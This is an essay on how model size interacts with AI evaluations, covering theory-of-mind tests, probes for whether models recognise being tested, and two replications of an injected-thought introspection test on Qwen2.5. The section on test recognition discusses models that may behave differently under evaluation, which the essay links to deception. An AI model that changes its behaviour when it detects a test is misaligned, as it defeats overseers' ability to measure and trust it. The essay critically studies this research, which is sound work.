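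On five of the seven changes, the reasoning models scored between 85% and 100%, and Claude without reasoning scored 70%. Every model scored zero on the other two changes, the transparent containers and the switch from "in" to "on", except that GPT-5 got half marks for the transparent containers. The same models had scored almost perfectly on ordinary false-belief stories.

In one of the failed stories, Adu leaves a flower on a chest and Lin moves it while Adu is out. In its reasoning, Claude called this a "classic false belief task" and concluded that Adu would look on the chest, although he would be able to see the flower when he came in. That looks like a remembered answer to a familiar type of question. De Haan and colleagues prefer the explanation that the models cannot picture the scene. Adding to the story that Adu sees the flower in its new place would help to decide between these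 explanations, because a model that had only failed to picture the scene should then answer correctly.

The study used only two questions per change, and models got credit for correcting themselves after a follow-up question, so its percentages are rough. It is better evidence about reasoning than about size, because the developers of GPT-5 and Claude do not publish parameter counts, and Claude improved when reasoning was switched on, without any change in size.

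Recent models differ widely on a harder kind of task. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tested whether models could plan and act to make someone else hold a particular belief. The differences it reports between groups imply that on the false-belief tasks, GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of trials, people in 55%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 47% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 34%. Claude 3.5 Haiku never succeeded. The older false-belief failures are therefore not a limit on what language models can do, but these models differ in too many ways to attribute the gaps in their success rates to size.

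### Do larger models recognise tests?

A model that recognises a test might try harder, or give the answer it expects the researcher to want. If larger models are better at recognising tests, they could pass a test for a behaviour they rarely show in ordinary use. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025), Chaudhary, Su and colleagues report studying 15 models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters, and claim that recognition of tests grows with size according to a power law.

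They used linear probes, which look for a direction in a model's activations that separates two kinds of input. They ran a set of 203 contrasting examples through each model and averaged the activations at each layer for testing and for ordinary use. The probe is the difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1:

v = (m_test − m_use) / ‖m_test − m_use‖

They then took 400 other prompts, half from evaluations and half from ordinary use, and measured how far each prompt's activations pointed along v. They scored each layer by its AUROC, the probability that a random prompt of one kind ranks above a random prompt of the other, where 0.5 is chance. For each model, they plotted the best layer's distance from 0.5.

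The paper names only ten models outside the Qwen family, which it left out of the main analysis.

| Family | Sizes | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0.27B, 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8B, 70B | 2 |
| Phi-3 | 3.6B, 14B | 2 |
| GPT-OSS | 20B | 1 |

Only Gemma 3 has enough sizes to show a trend within a family, and its largest model was an outlier. The Qwen models did not follow the trend either. Chaudhary and colleagues excluded them because of unusual results and earlier reports that Qwen had trained on some benchmarks, but removing a family that does not fit makes any law look more general. The text gives no exponent for the power law. Choosing the best layer also slightly favours larger models, because they have more layers. Scoring probes by their distance from 0.5 counts a probe that ranks the prompts backwards as a success.

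In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) applied nearly the same method to 11 models, including six sizes of Qwen2.5. Manek also asked each model directly whether each prompt came from an evaluation or from real use.

| Family and sizes | Best probe score | Accuracy when asked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5: 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B, 7B, 14B, 32B | 0.71, 0.79, 0.79, 0.69, 0.75, 0.73 | 56%, 49%, 48%, 59%, 62%, 59% |
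| Gemma 2: 2B, 9B, 27B | 0.76, 0.66, 0.59 | 77%, 61%, 51% |
| Llama 3.2: 1B, 3B | 0.87, 0.69 | 51%, 52% |

The probe scores rise and fall in Qwen2.5 and decline with size in Gemma 2. This counts against a law that holds for every model family. It does not show that the original measurements were wrong, because the two main analyses have no models in common.

A high probe score shows that a model's activations contain information that separates the two sets of prompts. The model may never use that information, which could be as simple as a difference in topic or style. Llama 3.2 1B had the highest probe score, but it did no better than chance when Manek asked it directly, and it gave a readable answer only 60% of the time. Chaudhary and colleagues suggest that their trend could help forecast deceptive behaviour in larger models, but they measured only activations, not behaviour.

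Manek also checked whether the models had memorised the prompts. Given the first 60% of a prompt, the models produced continuations that overlapped little with the real ending (0.11 to 0.16 on a scale where 1 is identical), and the overlap showed no clear trend with model size. All 11 models predicted the test prompts less well than a comparison set, although that set shared some material with the test. These checks make word-for-word memory an unlikely explanation, but neither rules out general familiarity with writing about AI evaluations.

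For the contradiction screen, a behavioural check is more useful than a probe. The researcher could ask each model to tidy up a note that contains a contradiction before she sends it to a colleague, and count how often the model points the contradiction out. If the larger model does this no more often than the small one, its pass on the original screen may depend on the test-like question. But the ordinary request is also less explicit, so she should add a version that asks for mistakes without mentioning contradictions or looking like a test.

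### Answers that happen to be right

The question "Does this note contradict itself?" suggests that it might. A more neutral wording is "Is this note consistent or contradictory?", asked once with the options in each order. The researcher can also ask "Is this note consistent?", which makes "no" the right answer for a contradictory note. A model that has found the contradiction should answer "yes" to the original question and "no" to this one, while a model that has learned to agree with questions will answer "yes" to both.

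Fluency alone can create a size effect. Suppose a small model answers "yes" to 24 of the 40 contradictory notes and gives unreadable replies to the other 16, while a larger model answers "yes" to all 40. If the larger model also answers "yes" to 39 of the 40 corrected notes, it is only better at producing the word "yes".

A model can even outscore people because of a habit in how it answers. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* compared GPT and LLaMA2 models with 1,907 people on a range of tests. LLaMA2 outperformed people only on the test about faux pas, where a speaker says something awkward without realising it. When the researchers varied how likely it was that the speaker knew the relevant fact, they found that the advantage was illusory, possibly because LLaMA2 tended to answer that the speaker didn't know, whatever the story.

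### When the larger model fails

GPT-4 made the opposite kind of error on the same test. It matched or exceeded people on tests of false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection, but did badly on faux pas. The follow-up attributed this to extreme caution about committing to a conclusion rather than a failure to make the inference. A researcher who saw only the original scores would have wrongly concluded that LLaMA2 had the ability and GPT-4 lacked it.

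The same mistake is possible within a model family. Post-training may make a larger model decline a question, ask for more information or hedge, and a scoring rule that counts those replies as wrong will make it look as if the model has lost an ability. Gemma 2's accuracy at recognising tests fell from 77% at 2B to 51% at 27B, but a model that always gave the same label would also score 50% on a set with equal numbers of test and non-test prompts. Counting how often the larger model gave each label would show whether it had stopped distinguishing the prompts or strongly preferred one answer.

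To find out whether the larger model lacks an ability, the researcher should first separate refusals and hedged replies from wrong answers. She can then tell the model that a best guess is acceptable, or ask which of two answers is more likely, and include items where the cautious answer is wrong. If the developer has released the base model, she can also compare the probabilities it gives to the two answers. If the larger model succeeds on any of these tests, with the usual controls, this shows that it can do the task and that its default behaviour hid the ability. If it fails them all, a real decline becomes more plausible, though scores on some tasks fall and then rise as models grow, so a still larger model may recover.

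## A worked case: one introspection test on six sizes of Qwen2.5

Two independent researchers have tested six sizes of Qwen2.5 for a simple form of introspection. In one replication, scores rise from 0.5B to 14B and then collapse at 32B, while in the other every size scores zero. Both researchers self-published without peer review, so neither set of scores is strong evidence by itself. But they gave enough detail to show how refusals, the strength of an intervention and the scoring rule can change the apparent effect of size.

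### How the test works

Lindsey (2026), a researcher at Anthropic, introduced the test in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. The idea is to change a model's internal state in a known way and see whether the model can report the change. To get a direction that stands for "bread", for example, the researcher records the model's activations at one layer for the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracts the average activations for the same prompt with other words:

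v = h(bread) − average h(other words)

The researcher then multiplies this vector by a chosen injection strength and adds it to the activations at that layer while the model processes a question about its own state.

The model reads a prompt saying that a researcher can inject "thoughts" and will do so in half the trials. It must then answer whether it detects one and what it is about. A second language model grades the reply. To pass, the reply must be coherent, claim to detect a thought and then name the right concept. The order matters because the vector for "bread" also makes the model more likely to write that word. A model that writes "bread" before claiming to detect a thought may only be commenting on its own output.

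Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 passed about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength. None of the production models claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without an injection. Among the other Claude models, scores did not rise clearly with general ability, and some older models did worse partly because they were reluctant to take part. The original study is therefore not evidence that the ability appears at a particular size.

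### What other tests on open models have found

The basic result has held up in open models. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) tested Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B on 821 concepts and found no false alarms in 80 control trials. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection in 4% to 54% of usable replies, but it named the right concept in at most 14%. About three quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple". A model can therefore be much better at detecting an injection than at naming the concept, and this difference won't show up under a scoring rule that requires both.

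A "yes" may not mean that the model detected anything. In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B whether it had detected an injected thought, and asked it unrelated questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater. Injections raised the model's preference for "yes" almost equally on both kinds of question, with a correlation of 0.999 across 40 settings. *Introspection or entropy?*, a forum post about 14 open models, proposes that an injection makes a model less sure of its normal answer, so a confident "no" moves towards "yes". The post also argues that the vector itself can produce a correct name for the injected thought, because it is still active while the model writes its reply.

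Prompt wording can matter more than any of this. *Small Models Can Introspect, Too* (Vogel, 2025) found that Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a programming version of Qwen2.5, at first appeared unable to introspect but gave "yes" a slightly higher probability after an injection. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) then injected a concept into an earlier part of the conversation and removed the vector before asking about it. With a plain question, the probability of "yes" was 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. When they added a document explaining how a model might access its earlier states, the figures rose to 39.9% and 0.8%. The same document lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.3-70B from 75% to 38%, so a prompt that helps one model may harm another.

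Post-training can also affect detection, even when the number of parameters stays the same. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested OLMo-3.1-32B at successive stages of its training. The base model and the model trained on example replies could not tell injections from controls. After the next stage, in which the model learned from pairs of better and worse replies, its detection rate was 9.8 percentage points above its false-alarm rate. The study also found that a learned tendency to refuse or to deny inner states hides some of the ability in several models, including Qwen2.5-14B.

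### Scores that rise and then collapse

The first replication on Qwen2.5 is Open Introspection, a project that its author, an independent researcher, introduces in the blog post *Why I'm Doing This*. The main experiment ran 24,600 trials on the instruction-tuned models, using four concepts (silence, fear, celebration and ocean) and a range of layers and injection strengths. The model was asked whether it noticed anything unusual about its processing. It passed an injected trial if it reported something unusual that matched the concept, and failed a control trial if it reported anything unusual. Net detection is the pass rate on injected trials minus the failure rate on controls.

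The grader also counted refusals, such as "As an AI, I don't experience thoughts", as failures on both kinds of trial. That makes sense after an injection, but a refusal on a control trial is not a false alarm, because the model has not claimed to notice anything. The last column of this table shows net detection recalculated with refusals counted as "no report" in both conditions.

| Size | Passes, injected | Failures, control | Published net, points | Refusals, all trials | Recalculated net, points |
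|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 21.5% | 56.2% | −34.8 | 19.8% | −35 to +5 |
| 1.5B | 26.1% | 38.9% | −12.8 | 19.5% | about +14 |
| 3B | 33.9% | 5.5% | +28.4 | 3.5% | +28 to +34 |
| 7B | 39.8% | 8.5% | +31.3 | 3.1% | +31 to +38 |
| 14B | 42.4% | 1.4% | +41.1 | 0.2% | about +41 |
| 32B | 15.9% | 64.6% | −48.8 | 43.9% | about +16 |

The 32B figure follows from the project's own breakdown. Nearly all of the 64.6% of control trials that looked like false positives were refusals. Among control replies that were not refusals, 0.8% were false alarms, which is about 0.3% of all control trials. Net detection is therefore 15.9 − 0.3, or about 16 points.

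The recalculated figures for the smaller models assume equal numbers of injected and control trials, as the 32B percentages imply. For most sizes, the project does not report how refusals were split between the two conditions, so the table gives the possible range. At 0.5B, even if every refusal had been on a control trial, net detection would be only about +5.

When the project excluded refusals, the 32B model's score rose to +20.0 and the 1.5B model's to +13.2. In the published scores, net detection first becomes positive between 1.5B and 3B. Excluding refusals moves that point to between 0.5B and 1.5B, although the models are the same. The project did not make this correction for the 0.5B model, which refused about as often as the 1.5B model.

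The 0.5B model's score of −34.8 is compatible with a model that cannot tell injected trials from controls. Suppose a model is unaffected by injections, reports something unusual in half of all trials, and matches the concept by chance in a fifth of those reports. It passes 10% of injected trials and fails 50% of controls, for a net score of −40. The score is negative because any unusual report in a control counts as a false alarm, while a hit must also match the concept.

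### Why leaving out refusals biases the comparison

At 32B, the model refused in 65% of control trials but only 23% of injected ones. Excluding refusals therefore leaves about a third of the controls and about three quarters of the injected trials, so the injection itself affects which trials are compared.

Suppose that in 65 of every 100 trials, the model would make up an unusual experience if it did not refuse. On control trials it refuses all 65 times, so none of these inventions appears as a false alarm. If an injection only stopped some of the refusals, the model would invent experiences on injected trials, a few would match the concept by luck, and the score would be positive without any detection. Counting refusals as "no report" keeps all the trials but does not solve this problem, because refusals would still lower the false-alarm rate.

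Leaving out refusals also changes the mix of injection strengths. The 32B model refused 58% of injected trials at strength 1.5, 23% at 3, 2% at 5 and none at 8. Its corrected score is therefore weighted towards stronger injections, whereas the 14B model's score covers nearly all its trials at every strength.

A random vector of the same length would be a better control. If it stopped refusals as often as a concept vector did but the replies did not match the concept, the concept vector would have to be doing more than stopping refusals. Another option is to use a prompt or model version that rarely produces refusals in either condition. Open Introspection also tested Coder-32B, which never refused. It passed 59.7% of injected trials and gave false alarms on 1.2% of controls, for a net score of +58.5. Refusals cannot have distorted that result, but Coder-32B also differs from the ordinary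 32B model in other ways.

### What 24,600 trials leave uncertain

These trials used only four concepts, and the results varied greatly between them. Averaged over the 3B, 7B and 14B models, net detection was 66 points for silence, 34 for fear, 21 for celebration and 17 for ocean. Treating these four as a sample of possible concepts gives an average of about 35 points, with a standard error of about 11. More trials with the same four words would barely reduce that standard error. Without silence, the average falls to 24.

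The grader was also lenient. It passed one reply for "ocean" because the reply described a feeling as "unusual and very very big". The researcher had checked the grader against 192 labelled replies, some of them labelled by Claude. In a held-out set, the grader agreed with 88% of the passes and 96% of the failures. All those replies came from the 3B model, so the grader may have been less accurate on the disjointed text of the 0.5B model or the refusals of the 32B one.

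Comparing the scores with Anthropic's raises the same concern. The 14B model passed 42% of injected trials on average across all settings, twice the rate of Claude Opus 4.1 at its best setting. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining injections, only 2 of 50 replies suggested introspection. The 14B model's higher score is more likely due to a looser scoring rule than to introspecting twice as well as Opus 4.1.

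### Zero at every size

The second replication, *Same size, different mind*, is a post on its author's newsletter. It used six concepts with 12 trials each and three random seeds, for 216 trials per model in each condition. The controls were trials with no injection and trials with a random vector of the same length. In the first run, every Qwen2.5 model from 0.5B to 32B scored 0 out of 216.

The author also tested Coder-32B, in which others had reported the effect, and it scored zero as well. This suggested a fault in the experiment rather than that introspection needs a model larger than 32B. A positive control had shown that the grader could recognise an ideal reply, but it had not tested the injection.

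The author then measured how far the injection shifted the model's next-token probabilities. The shift was 0.012 for a concept vector and 0.009 for a random one, on a scale where 0 means no change. The injection was 4 to 18 times weaker than in Anthropic's experiments, because the author had taken its strength from an earlier study that aimed to steer a model's writing while keeping it coherent. Clean controls could not have revealed this problem, because an injection that does almost nothing also produces no false alarms.

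A stronger positive control would test the whole procedure. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) used a model trained to report injections, and checked that the procedure could detect the model's success on directions it had not trained on. Hits and false alarms were 5.15 standard deviations apart, which is close to perfect separation. If such a model had scored zero in the Qwen2.5 experiment, the author would have known that the injection, the prompt or the grading was faulty.

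Before looking at any new scores, the author set the strength for the second run at twice the length of the concept vector, as in Anthropic's main examples. This is much better than raising the strength until something passes. However, the author also replaced the grading setup, because the old one had recorded some grades as failures without warning when its credit ran out. The measured shift in probabilities is good evidence that the first injection was too weak, but the change in scores could partly reflect the new grader.

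| Model | Named the concept | Claimed to detect a thought | Coherent replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B Instruct | 0% | 13.0% | 0.5% |
| 1.5B Instruct | 0% | 2.3% | 16.7% |
| 3B Instruct | 0% | 17.6% | 86.1% |
| 7B Instruct | 0% | 30.6% | 59.7% |
| 14B Instruct | 0% | 2.3% | 89.4% |
| 32B Instruct | 0% | 47.2% | 94.4% |

Some of these zeros are much weaker evidence than others. The grader required a coherent reply, and the 0.5B model gave only one in 216 trials, so its score is effectively 0 out of 1. The 1.5B model gave 36. If each of those had a 2.3% chance of naming the concept, which is Coder-32B's rate in this run, the model would still score zero 43% of the time. The injection was too weak for every model in the first run and may have been too strong for the two smallest in the second.

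The 32B model claimed to detect a thought in 47% of injected trials and never without an injection. The author concludes that the model registers the injection but cannot name it. That conclusion would fit what Lederman and Mahowald found in much larger models, but the claims could also come from the general shift towards "yes" that Hahami and colleagues found. Asking the model unrelated questions whose correct answer is "no" would help to distinguish the two explanations. So would the rate of such claims under random vectors, which the post does not give.

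### Five replies out of 216

Coder-32B named the injected concept in 5 of 216 trials in the second run, compared with none for the ordinary 32B model. The post treats this as a real difference caused by post-training, but also calls it an observation that needs testing on more pairs of models. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.06 for 5 against 0. If the two models had the same true rate, a split at least this uneven would occur about 6% of the time.

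The published 95% confidence interval for Coder-32B, 1.4% to 2.8%, is too narrow. Its ends are 1/72 and 2/72, so the calculation probably treated the three seeds, with 72 trials each, as three measurements. The Wilson interval for 5 out of 216 is 1.0% to 5.3%. By the rule of three, the ordinary model's true rate could be as high as 1.4%, so the two models' ranges overlap.

The evidence that Coder-32B responded to the injections at all is stronger. It named the concept in 5 of 216 injection trials and none of 432 control trials, which gives a p-value of about 0.004. Both p-values assume independent trials, though. The post does not give the results for each concept, and five successes with one easy concept would be much weaker evidence than five spread over several.

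The post is also incorrect in saying that the two 32B models differ only in post-training. Alibaba's technical report on the Coder models describes continued pretraining on more than 5.5 trillion tokens, most of them code, before instruction tuning. The extra pretraining, the different post-training or both could explain a difference between the models. Comparing their base versions would not show which, because base models generally fail this test.

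### Why the two sets of scores disagree

| | Open Introspection | *Same size, different mind*, second run |
|---|---|---|
| Injection strength | A range, including 1.5 to 8 at 32B | 2 |
| Layers | Several | One, 60% of the way through |
| Concepts | 4 | 6 |
| A pass requires | A report of something unusual that matches the concept | A coherent reply that names the concept |
| Refusal on a control trial | Counts as a false positive | Does not count as naming the concept |
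| Random-vector control | None reported | Yes |

Injection strength explains part of the disagreement. Both projects appear to multiply the concept vector by the strength, so their strengths should be roughly comparable. In Open Introspection, the ordinary 32B model did best at strengths of 4 to 5 and Coder-32B at about 3. A strength of 2 is further below the ordinary model's best range than Coder-32B's, so testing both models at 2 may have favoured Coder-32B.

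Testing a single layer and strength can also miss an ability. Hahami and colleagues gave models ten sentences, injected a vector into one of them and asked which one. Averaged over all settings, Llama-3B's accuracy was 14.4%, barely above the 10% expected by chance, but at its best setting it was right every time. *Same size, different mind* avoided trying many settings because one might succeed by luck. It is safer to choose each model's layer and strength using some concepts and then test them on other concepts.

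The scoring rule probably accounts for much of the rest. A reply about stillness and emptiness could count as "silence" in Open Introspection, but would be less likely to pass under a rule that required the concept to be named. Grading both projects' saved replies by both rules would show how much this matters, without rerunning the Qwen models.

Both replications seem to have injected the vector during the reply, whereas Lindsey, at Anthropic, began just before the final question. In early tests on the 3B model, the Open Introspection researcher found a pass rate of about 50% when the injection covered the whole prompt. A later run of 80 trials, with injection only during the reply, gave about 14%. Timing could therefore explain part of the difference between the replications and the original.

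### What the two replications show about size

The strongest conclusion both replications support is that Coder-32B reported injected concepts more often than the ordinary 32B model did. The gap was large in Open Introspection and small and uncertain in *Same size, different mind*. The two models have the same number of parameters, so the gap must come from differences in training or in how well the test suited each model.

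These results do not establish a size at which introspection appears. In Open Introspection, the recalculated scores rise up to 14B and then fall, but this pattern rests on four concepts and a lenient grader. The zeros in *Same size, different mind* come from a single setting that left the smallest model almost unable to write a coherent sentence, and they neither contradict nor support a rise with size.

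Experiments on Llama better indicate whether small models lack the capacity for such a task. In a five-sentence version, where chance is 20%, Hahami and colleagues found that Llama-1B scored no better than chance, while the 3B model reached about 65% and the 8B model about 88% at their best settings. This looks like a threshold between 1B and 3B. When they then trained each model briefly on ten-sentence examples, the 1B model's average score rose from 9.6% to 60.6%, while the 8B model's rose only from 16.8% to 28.3%.

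A model with 1 billion parameters is therefore large enough to locate an injection, at least after training. This does not show that Llama-1B could introspect before the training, because *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) points out that fine-tuning may create a mechanism for one task instead of revealing a general capacity. The same training on Qwen2.5-0.5B would test whether that model is too small for the task. Another useful experiment would be to repeat the comparison of the two 32B models with more concepts and a separately chosen strength for each. The second run of *Same size, different mind*, with seven models and three conditions, cost about $20 in total.
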